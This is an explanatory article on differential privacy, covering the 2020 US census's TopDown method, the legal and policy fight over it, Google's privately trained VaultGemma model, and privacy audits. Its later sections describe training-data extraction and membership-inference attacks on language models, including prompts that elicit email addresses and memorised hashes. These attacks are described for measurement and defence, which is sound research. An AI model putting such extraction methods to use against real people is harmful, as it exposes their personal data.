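The real noise was larger, because each level divided its share of the budget among several sets of counts. But the last column still shows why the algorithm works from larger areas to smaller ones. If each block had independent noise, the total for a group of 100 blocks would have an error with a standard deviation of about 31. The algorithm makes the block counts add up to the group's own count, whose noise has a standard deviation of only about 1. The Bureau gave single blocks little of the budget because few people need accurate figures for one block, while many need them for a district made of hundreds.

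### Raising ε

The Bureau tested the algorithm on data from the 2010 census and published the results so that users could compare them with the original tables. Test versions from 2020 had a total ε of 4.5. City governments, tribal leaders, demographers and civil rights groups complained about errors for small places and minorities, and the Bureau raised ε to 12.2 in the April 2021 version. After more complaints, it settled on 19.61 in June 2021, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Later tables from the same census used more of the privacy budget.

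Users had asked mainly for accurate racial data, because courts apply the Voting Rights Act by examining the racial makeup of districts. The Bureau therefore aimed to report the share of the largest racial or ethnic group accurately to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time, even in block groups with as few as 450 people.

An ε of 17.14 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 28 million, but this figure overstates the risk, as it does for DP-SGD. A ρ of 2.56 corresponds to a μ of about 2.3 in Gaussian DP, which limits the best attack to detecting roughly half of the records at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The guarantee is still weak by academic standards, which shows how far the Bureau had moved towards favouring accuracy over privacy.

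### Errors from noise and errors from post-processing

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but post-processing can push counts in a predictable direction. Suppose a tract has four blocks, all 20 of its Native American residents live in the first block, and the algorithm has already fixed the tract's Native American count at 20.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
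| True count | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy count | 19 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| After post-processing | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains the non-negative numbers adding up to 20 that are closest to the noisy counts. Post-processing reduced the total error from 6 to 4. But an empty block's count can only go up, and because the total is fixed, the count for the block where people live has to go down. The census data have roughly 16 billion combinations of block and type for 331 million people, so nearly all the true counts are zero and this happens constantly. The Bureau found that post-processing had caused much of the error in its first test data, from October 2019. It then changed the algorithm to determine population totals before the more detailed counts.

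*The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (2021), by Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined the version with ε = 12.2. They found that it systematically undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts, partly because the Bureau gave priority to the largest group in each area. Courts currently require a state's congressional districts to have almost exactly equal populations, and the errors were large enough to break this rule. They also found that someone with names and addresses could still accurately predict individuals' race from the protected data.

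A voter's surname and neighbourhood support a good guess even without that voter's own record, so the last finding is not a failure of differential privacy. The finding about equal districts is more troubling, but the old data did not make districts exactly equal either, because a census always misses some people and counts others twice, and people move house before the first election in the new districts. *Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2021), a study of Texas, found that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerably balanced populations and detect racially polarised voting.

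The best comparison is *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), by Kenny, McCartan and colleagues. It used the noisy counts from before post-processing, which the Bureau had by then released, and two runs of TopDown on the 2010 census to study the two kinds of error separately. The noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. Post-processing removed much of the noise, and the final data were about as accurate as data protected by swapping. For both methods, the errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people.

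This finding, from a group that had criticised the method earlier, weakens the claim that differential privacy ruined the 2020 census. But it depends on the high final ε, and the version with ε = 4.5 would have done worse. Users did have a new reason to complain, because they could now see errors such as blocks with occupied houses but no residents, or only children. The Bureau told users to combine blocks instead of relying on single ones.

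### Alabama and Florida go to court

Alabama sued the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, in March 2021. The state argued that the Bureau was about to give it deliberately false figures for redistricting, and objected to the late delivery of the data. In June three federal judges refused to block the new method. The Bureau had not yet released the final data, so the judges considered any harm from the noise speculative. Alabama dropped the case that September.

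Two Republican groups in Florida, some of their officers and Representative Byron Donalds filed the second lawsuit four years later. The original *Complaint* (2025) challenged differential privacy and group quarters imputation, a method for estimating how many people live in dormitories, nursing homes and similar places that did not respond. WUSF (2025), a Florida public broadcaster, pointed out that the Bureau had chosen both methods during Donald Trump's first term. His supporters had blamed the following administration for the census.

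*Plaintiffs' motion for summary judgment* (2025) argued that both methods were illegal sampling and had deprived Florida of two seats in the House of Representatives. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) cited the Bureau's own estimate that it had undercounted Florida by 3.48%, or about three quarters of a million people. The Daily Signal's *Census Battle* (2026) quotes the president of America First Legal, which represents the plaintiffs, as saying that manipulating census data manipulates political power.

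The undercount is real, but differential privacy cannot have caused it. The 3.48% figure comes from a follow-up survey that estimates how many people the census missed, and TopDown did not change the Bureau's state totals, which are used to allocate House seats. The noise could only have affected districts within Florida. Retirees and students who joined the case to defend the census argued in *Intervenor defendants' opposition to plaintiffs' motion for summary judgment* (2025) that the laws the plaintiffs relied on do not restrict methods used for other purposes.

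The courts never ruled on that question. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* reports that the judges dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint two weeks later, and the court dismissed it on 7 July because they had not shown a harm that entitled them to sue. The first ruling was unanimous, according to the Elias Law Group, which represents the retirees and students. Democracy Docket's *Court blocks right-wing effort to rig Census count* reports that Judge Steven Merryday dissented from the second and wanted the court to establish more of the facts.

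The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues asked the justices, on behalf of the Trump administration, to uphold the dismissal. They describe the case as a dispute about imputation and timing, and neither of the two questions they present concerns differential privacy. The Court scheduled the case for its conference of 13 November 2026, according to the docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026).

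### Order 216-26

By then, the Commerce Department had banned the method itself. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026. It applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes figures such as gross domestic product. It divides methods of protecting data into three categories:

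- Coarsening makes figures less detailed, for example by rounding them, combining groups or giving ranges. The agencies must prefer it for every product.
- Suppression withholds figures. The agencies may use it only as a last resort, when a law forbids coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.
- Noise infusion adds random values to data. The agencies may not use it at all.

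The ban covers more than differential privacy. Bureau leaders said at a public session that they would also apply it to swapping, the method used in 2010, so the Bureau cannot return to that method, according to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026). The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also lists synthetic data among the banned methods.

The ban also rules out any other form of differential privacy, because every form needs randomness, and coarsening and suppression normally follow fixed rules. If the Bureau rounds counts to the nearest ten, 524 becomes 520 and 525 becomes 530. An attacker who knows about 524 people can then tell from the published figure whether Jessie is the 525th.

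The order gives accuracy as its main reason, making "accurate and objective information" a primary objective and declaring noise inconsistent with the department's policies. It cites no study of how accurate the alternatives are. It states that it does not override any law, so Title 13 still applies. The Census Bureau says noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. It calls the order a "positive shift" but concedes that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of the data, especially for small areas and groups.

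### The brewery example

Dwork makes the most detailed criticism in *An American privacy emergency*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog that Abowd and five other researchers also signed. The post extends an example by the economist Nathan Goldschlag to show how coarsened figures can reveal exact ones.

A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the number of brewery workers in North Bend would reveal that brewery's answer, which Title 13 forbids. The Census Bureau therefore combines firms until every published total covers two firms. The table below uses invented figures. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned.

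| Published total | Firms included | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-related firms in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 17 |
| Beer-related firms in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 29 |
| Breweries in the county | Both breweries | 32 |
| Publicly owned firms in the county | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 21 |

The last two totals add up to 53, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the 29 workers at the South Bend firms leaves 24, which is twice the North Bend brewery's workforce, so it has 12 workers. The North Bend bottler then has 17 − 12 = 5, the South Bend brewery 32 − 12 = 20, and the South Bend bottler 21 − 12 = 9. Together, the four totals reveal the number of workers at every firm, although each total looked safe by itself.

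Random noise makes this calculation inexact. If the published totals were 17, 31, 30 and 21, the same steps would give the North Bend brewery 10 workers instead of 12. That would still be a good estimate, so hiding the size of a business takes noise comparable to its whole workforce. The example shows that combining groups can fail to hide a business's size, but it doesn't show how much noise would be enough.

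It also leaves out rounding, which the order allows. Suppose the Bureau also publishes the number of bottling workers, which is 14, and rounds every total to the nearest ten. The five totals are then 20, 30, 30, 20 and 10, and the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 8 to 16 workers. Dwork and the co-signers therefore overstate the risk when they write that, without noise, elementary calculations destroy confidentiality. But each further table would narrow the range, and rounding has no composition rule that the Bureau could use to decide when to stop publishing tables. The 2003 theorem applies to rounding errors as much as to random ones, so with enough tables the Bureau would have to round very coarsely or publish less.

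### Arguments for and against the ban

The case for the order is strongest where noise makes figures look absurd. Simon Kissane, a commenter on the post by Dwork, pointed to Kiryas Joel, a village in New York whose residents are mostly Hasidic Jews. The 2020 census lists 17 Native Americans there. Kissane doubted the figure but could not tell whether it came from noise, a mistake or actual residents. A coarse figure such as "fewer than 50" would at least be true, and readers can understand it without knowing statistics. Aaronson agreed that implausible results are a real drawback of differential privacy and that its supporters could explain it better.

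Supporters can also point out that the Bureau chose an ε that gives only weak formal protection, and that critics of the 2010 experiment have never accepted that it showed a credible threat. Ministers and elected officials may legitimately decide how a country should weigh accuracy against privacy, since no theorem can settle that. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* accepts that such choices are a matter of policy, but warns that a policy can demand more than any method can deliver.

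The order's main weakness is that it removes the methods that often give the best combination of accuracy and privacy, rather than choosing a balance between the two. The Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data* argues that slightly wrong employment figures for a small county are more useful than an exact figure for the whole state, which may be all the agencies can publish without noise. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* notes that the worst-case guarantee let the Bureau publish more detailed tables and report the effect on their accuracy more openly than before. Abowd and colleagues also tested suppression in their 2023 paper and found that it only partly prevented reconstruction and made the data useless for redistricting.

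Dwork and the co-signers attribute the order to politics, tracing it to Project 2025, a conservative programme for government, and to the Center for Renewing America, founded by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought. They quote the centre's complaint that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' status even if the census asked about citizenship. One group of supporters wanted this information, but the order itself doesn't mention citizenship. Title 13 would forbid identifying individual non-citizens from published tables, whatever method the Bureau used.

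Critics also object to how the department made the decision. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately, without public comment or known precedent. Dwork and the co-signers write that the department bypassed legally required procedures. The Census Project describes such orders as internal directives that don't require public notice, though many people at its session thought an order was inadequate for so large a change. By contrast, the Bureau had spent years publishing test data and collecting complaints before it chose ε for 2020.

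### Effects so far

The order covers only new products, so the 2020 tables will not change. The Census Bureau set out its plans in August 2026. Most economic indicators already rely on suppression and will stay the same, but the Bureau is still looking for a way to replace noise in County Business Patterns, which contains the kind of data in the brewery example. Outside researchers who use confidential records in the Bureau's secure data centres may still add noise to their results. Staff may do the same in working papers if they state that the views are their own.

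The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of subjects such as income and housing, is in a harder position. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the data users' association APDU, blames the order for delaying the survey indefinitely. The Bureau plans to phase in new methods by 2029. According to the Data Foundation's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, the Bureau also expects the first fully compliant five-year file then.

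The ban is meant to apply to every product, but the Bureau will keep adding noise to its data on jobs and employers for now. These data depend on unemployment insurance records that states supply voluntarily, and about a dozen of the agreements with states require noise. The Bureau will continue to add it until those states agree to new terms.

According to Dwork, the Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again for the 2030 census. It now intends to publish test data in mid-2027, produced with other methods, and ask for comments. The hardest problem will be the block figures for redistricting. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the order may end the publication of key statistics that states use to draw districts. Rounding the population of each block would introduce errors that add up when a state combines thousands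 of blocks into a district. But if the Bureau publishes exact figures for race and age in every block, it will recreate the conditions that made the 2010 reconstruction possible.

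## VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it had trained with differential privacy from the start. VaultGemma is a general model, whereas Google's private Gboard models only suggested the next word on a phone. It belongs to Gemma, a family of Google language models whose weights anyone can download.

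Google trained VaultGemma on the same text it had used for Gemma 2, which contains 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from English web pages, code and science articles (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Google divided the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and ran DP-SGD for 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

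### Why the batches are so large

The total noise in DP-SGD grows with the size of the model. With d parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical length of

σC√d / L,

where σ is the noise multiplier, C the clipping norm and L the batch size. The square root comes from Pythagoras' theorem, which gives the combined length of d independent errors at right angles to each other.

For a billion parameters, √d is about 31,600, so at VaultGemma's batch size the noise has a length of about 0.04C. With batches of 500 and the same σ, it would be about 39C. The average of the clipped gradients is never longer than C, and usually shorter because different texts pull the weights in different directions. The noise would then be at least 39 times as long as that average, and each step would go in an almost random direction. Smaller batches would allow a somewhat lower σ, since each sequence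 would take part less often, but not nearly low enough to make up for a batch a thousand times smaller.

Google could use such large batches and still keep ε low because the dataset is far larger. Its 13 trillion tokens fill roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch. A σ of 0.614 is therefore enough, whereas Abadi and colleagues needed values of 4 or more for small image collections.

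Training with differential privacy requires more computation. Each step processes about 530 million tokens, and the whole run processes 53 trillion, going through each sequence about four times. Google used 2,048 processors, each of which processed 64 batches of four sequences before every update of the weights.

Outsiders cannot fully check the privacy calculation. *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal*, a note on a personal website, lists details that Google has not published, including the clipping norm and the exact sampling rate.

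### Scaling laws for private training

Google chose these settings with scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the resources used to train it. The laws for ordinary training don't account for the noise added in private training, so McKenna, Huang and colleagues worked out new ones in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025).

Testing every combination of model size, batch size, number of steps, dataset size and ε would have taken too much computation. McKenna and colleagues assumed that batch size, dataset size and ε affect the loss mainly through the noise-batch ratio, which is σ divided by the batch size when C is 1. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, always with batches of 1,024, and recorded the loss during training. This showed how the loss depends on model size, number of steps and noise-batch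 ratio. Privacy accounting software can calculate the ratio for any ε, dataset and batch size without training a model. They combined these calculations with the training results to search for the best way to use a given amount of computation.

For the same amount of computation, the best private models are much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 10 billion parameters under the ordinary scaling laws and about 100 million under the private ones. Private training uses the saved computation for larger batches and more steps. Ordinary training works best with about 20 tokens per parameter, while private training with ε between 1 and 10 typically works best with between 1,000 and 100,000, and VaultGemma used about 53,000.

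McKenna and colleagues also compared three ways of using the same 10¹⁹ operations. One, a model with 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295, was close to optimal under the ordinary scaling laws, but it performed very badly at most values of ε. The best settings for private training could match the best of the three with a fifth of the computation.

For a fixed amount of data and a fixed ε, more computation eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model has 114 million parameters. Reducing the loss much further requires more data or a larger ε. To train a model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

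The experiments used an older type of model that fills in missing words, so the results might not have carried over to VaultGemma. Google refined the method, testing seven learning rates for each setting, and VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

### The price in capability

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

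| Test | VaultGemma | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three tests and loses on the other three. On ARC-Challenge, it does little better than guessing among four answers. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) estimate that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. VaultGemma is modeled on Gemma 2, so part of its gap to Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training methods.

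The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by having models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Software split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real article. On science topics, the real article supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same data but has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although these Wikipedia articles didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. VaultGemma beat GPT-2 on articles about recent AI systems, 43.2% to 27.7%.

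These models wrote false statements when they could have left out the facts they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, so wrong ones come up more often. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it learned only the facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none.

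These thresholds don't apply directly to VaultGemma, because the experiment used only 30 facts and had far less data than VaultGemma to average out the noise. But the conflict remains, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one sequence, whether it contains a private phone number or the only description of a rare disease.

### What a guarantee per sequence protects

An ε of 2 would be a fairly strong guarantee if it applied to each person, but VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together into one. It also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. Group privacy multiplies ε by the number of units involved, so a short document used seven times has an ε of 14. Someone whose address appears on 50 web pages has an ε of 100, which is practically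 no guarantee.

Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma responds essentially as if it had not been trained on a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. Where data clearly belong to particular users, as on Gboard, they recommend protecting each user instead of each sequence. Protecting each person is harder with web text, because one page may mention hundreds of people and nobody has a list of all the pages about a given person. Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, gives less warning of this limit. It advertises that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance", although privacy laws generally protect people and the model's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens.

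The guarantee also doesn't cover VaultGemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which Google had built earlier without differential privacy.

### Extracting repeated text

Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. It took about a million random samples of that data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when the test allowed a 10% error, while every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some text. Zero matches in a million random samples suggest that the true rate is below about three in a million.

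That figure is an average over the training data, and most of the samples probably contained text that occurs only once or a few times. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) looked for the text most at risk. They used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. The first 50 tokens of each passage have only one continuation anywhere in the Pile. They excluded passages with trivial continuations, such as one repeated word.

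| Model | Continued exactly | Continued with under 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%. The comparison does not show how much of its lower rate comes from differential privacy, because VaultGemma is also a less capable model and might have memorised less anyway.

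These results are consistent with the guarantee because it weakens quickly as text is repeated. Suppose a passage contains a long random password. Without the passage in the training data, the chance that training produces a model that completes the password is practically zero. With one copy in the data, the chance is at most δ. Each further copy in a separate sequence multiplies this limit by e² (about 7.4) and adds another δ.

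| Copies | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 10 | 1 in 120 |
| 12 | 46% |
| 13 or more | No limit |

A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur dozens of times in Google's much larger dataset, and at that many repetitions the guarantee no longer limits anything. Passages that a model could partly guess have even less protection.

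Diwan and colleagues could not confirm whether, or how often, the passages appeared in VaultGemma's training data, because Google has not published the data. But in one of their examples, VaultGemma correctly completed a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking code of 40 characters, from its first half. The odds of guessing the other 20 characters are about one in 10²⁴, so the hash must have been in the training data and, if the guarantee holds, very probably in more than five sequences.

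Their other test is weaker evidence. They gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is", using ten common first names. Two answers matched real people's details online, including the name and employer of a city council worker. But a model that has learned how organisations format email addresses can sometimes produce a real one by combining a common name with a known employer. Diwan and colleagues accept that these matches don't establish memorisation.

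Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by adding email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned four models on data in which each address or number appeared between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text that preceded it. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained without differential privacy, reproduced 46.9% of those that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. VaultGemma's private pre-training did not protect the fine-tuning data, and the model reproduced 6.3% of those that appeared 20 times and 45.8% of those that appeared 50 times.

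When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced anything, even when an item was repeated 50 times. The formal ε for an item repeated that often is 250, which is far too large to guarantee meaningful protection. Here DP-SGD protected more than it guaranteed, at least against the two simple attacks they tried. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed the leaks in some models but made no difference to VaultGemma at 50 repetitions, and Gemma 3 1B leaked more with clipping than without it.

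The protection made VaultGemma much less accurate. Its accuracy at sorting news articles by topic fell from 89% to 48%. On a three-answer test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing. But Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 examples and the same learning rate with and without noise. Larger batches would probably have made the drop smaller.

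### Public pre-training and private fine-tuning

Most work on private language models uses the same easier approach that De and colleagues used for images. Developers start with a model pre-trained on web text without differential privacy, then fine-tune it on sensitive data with DP-SGD. The reported ε covers only the fine-tuning data. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue that calling the resulting model private is misleading.

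Tramèr and colleagues' main example is a real person, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 had memorised from the web. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the model as privacy-preserving. Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee is excellent and that he published the number himself, in a report to the government years earlier. They doubt that this would satisfy him, because he shared the number for one purpose and the company used it for another. GPT-2's training data also included text that people had not chosen to publish, such as a long private chat about politics that someone had posted online, probably without the participants' knowledge.

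Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can add to the harm done by whoever published the data, because it can spread information far beyond the page where it was hard to find. Similarly, someone who compiles a stranger's scattered details and posts them does harm even if each detail was already public. They also worry that people who find their data in a "private" model will lose trust in differential privacy where it does protect everyone, as in a census.

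The argument is about what developers tell people, not about the theorem. A company could meet much of the objection by saying clearly which data its guarantee covers. It could also pre-train only on curated sources such as Wikipedia or on text whose authors have agreed to its use, as Tramèr and colleagues suggest, though developers value web text largely because there is so much of it. Another objection from Tramèr and colleagues would remain. The largest models, which gain most from public pre-training, are too big to run on people's own devices, so users have to send their private text to a company's servers.

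Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues cite this critique as a reason for training VaultGemma privately from the start. VaultGemma would almost certainly not have learned Peter W.'s number if it had appeared in only one sequence, but it might have learned it if dozens of websites had copied the report.

### Use in other language models

*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) describes VaultGemma as the first general language model with a billion parameters to be pre-trained with differential privacy. Google presents it mainly as a basis for research and for fine-tuning on sensitive data, and warns that it may perform worse than ordinary models of its size. No developer is known to have pre-trained a leading commercial language model with differential privacy.

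The results so far explain why other companies haven't trained models like VaultGemma. A company that pre-trained its main model with differential privacy would need far more computation for a model of the same size, and the model would be much less capable. In return, the company could offer a privacy guarantee for each training sequence, but the guarantee wouldn't cover widely copied text.

Fine-tuning is a more promising use, since it needs much less computation and companies often know whose data they are using. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), Google promoted the software behind VaultGemma to businesses for fine-tuning. The software company JetBrains has tried private fine-tuning for code completion, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Grigorenko and colleagues fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on the company's own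 code at ε ≈ 30. On one measure of how closely its suggestions matched the real code, the model scored 74.8, compared with 75.3 for a version fine-tuned without privacy on 100 times as much data. A membership inference attack scored 0.61 against the private version and 0.90 against the other, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. JetBrains uses the private model only for research.

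## Attacks used to test the guarantee

A membership inference attack like the one JetBrains used to compare two models can also show that a stated ε is false. The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, so finding one pair and one set that violate the inequality is enough to refute the claim. A promise to anonymise data "adequately" can't be refuted this way, because nobody can say which result would contradict it.

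A privacy audit is an attack that researchers run to measure a lower limit on an algorithm's true ε. The algorithm's privacy proof gives an upper limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the proof or the code contains a mistake. If it is below, the claim may still be false, because a better attack might have produced a lower limit above the proven one.

### The audit game

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, describe an audit as a game:

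1. The attacker chooses a dataset D and one extra example, often called a canary. D′ is D with the canary added.
2. The trainer picks D or D′ at random and trains a model on it.
3. The attacker examines the model and guesses which dataset the trainer used.

A single game shows little, since a coin flip wins half the time. Auditors therefore train hundreds or thousands of models and count how often the attacker guesses D′. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of such guesses among models trained on D′, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share among models trained on D. The definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which gives the lower limit:

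ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The measured rates depend partly on chance, so auditors use a lower confidence bound for the TPR and an upper confidence bound for the FPR. They usually calculate these bounds with the Clopper-Pearson method. Using the bounds limits how large an ε an audit can establish. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) calculates that an attacker who guesses correctly for 500 models of each kind establishes only that ε is at least 4.54, with 99% confidence, even if the training added no noise.

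### A published ε that was false

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that Timothy Stevens and colleagues had just published with its code. A model trained with it classified 98.9% of MNIST digits correctly, with a stated ε of 0.21 and δ of 0.00001. Abadi and colleagues had reached 97% at ε = 8.

The auditors' canary was a mislabeled image of a digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. A model trained on this image tends to have a lower loss on it, so the attacker guessed that the model was trained on D′ whenever the loss was below 2.64. Tramèr and colleagues chose the image and the threshold in trial runs, then discarded those models and trained 100,000 new ones on each dataset so that the choice could not bias the result.

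| | Trained with the canary | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Models for which the attacker guessed D′ | 4,922 | 174 |
| Measured rate | 4.922% | 0.174% |
| Cautious rate | at least 4.491% | at most 0.274% |

The attack missed 95% of the models that had seen the canary, but what matters is the ratio of the two rates. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of about 1.23, and the measured ratio was 28. With the cautious rates, the calculation is

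ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = ln 16.4,

so ε is above 2.79, more than ten times the stated value. The chance that bad luck produced this result is less than one in ten billion. About 1,000 models, or eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the stated ε with 99% confidence.

The auditors then found the cause in the code. Training used batches of 4,096 images and averaged their losses, which divided each image's gradient by 4,096 before the program clipped it. With a clipping limit of 1, one image could still change the total by up to 1, but the program set the noise as if the maximum change were 1/4,096, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the model much less accurate. The true ε of the faulty program may have been far higher than 2.79, which is only a lower bound.

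Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other programs with very similar mistakes, and argue that audits should be routine even when a proof is correct. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a "privacy debugger" for developers to use while they write software. It would inspect the program's internals, because tests that use only inputs and outputs work poorly on software with many linked components.

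### Giving the attacker more power

Many audits test whether DP-SGD protects people better than its proof guarantees. According to *Beyond Membership* (2025), Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans were the first to measure this, in 2019, and found a large gap between the proven ε and the leakage they could detect.

Jagielski and colleagues showed that weak attacks explained part of the gap between the proven and measured ε. They tested a small neural network trained on shopping records, with a proven ε of 4. Ordinary membership inference measured an ε of 0.04, while their own attack measured 0.46. Clipping limits how far one example can push the weights, so they designed a canary that pushes in the direction where the other data vary least, because a small push is easier to notice there.

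They also found that the starting weights matter. For models trained on clothing images with a proven ε of 8, they measured an ε of up to 1.90 when every model started from the same weights, but no more than 0.53 with the usual random start. The proof covers attackers who know the starting weights, so randomizing them does not lower the proven ε.

Nasr and colleagues then tested six attackers, each with more of the powers that the proof allows.

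| Attacker | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| API access | Add a random example and see the finished model's outputs |
| Poisoned example | Design the added example |
| Intermediate models | Also see the model during training |
| Adaptive example | Also change the added example during training |
| Gradient | Insert a gradient directly |
| Dataset | Also choose all the other data |

With a proven ε of 4 on CIFAR-10, the weakest attacker measured an ε of 0.31 and the strongest measured 3.6. Attackers gained more from inserting gradients and choosing the dataset than from seeing the intermediate models, which helped only slightly.

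The strongest attacker used a dataset that the untrained model already labelled perfectly, so the ordinary examples had almost no effect on the gradients. The learning rate was zero, so the weights never changed. Each update consisted of noise, either with or without the attacker's gradient. The proof covers this setup even though it would not train a useful model. The result means better accounting cannot reduce the proven ε of DP-SGD much further without assuming a weaker attacker.

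### Tighter and cheaper audits

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues estimated a value of ε close to the proven one, using ordinary datasets and only two training runs. Their canary is a gradient that is zero for every weight except one, where it equals the clipping norm C. The auditor gets a new measurement at each training step by looking at the noisy update for that weight. These values form a bell curve centred near 0 without the canary and near C with it.

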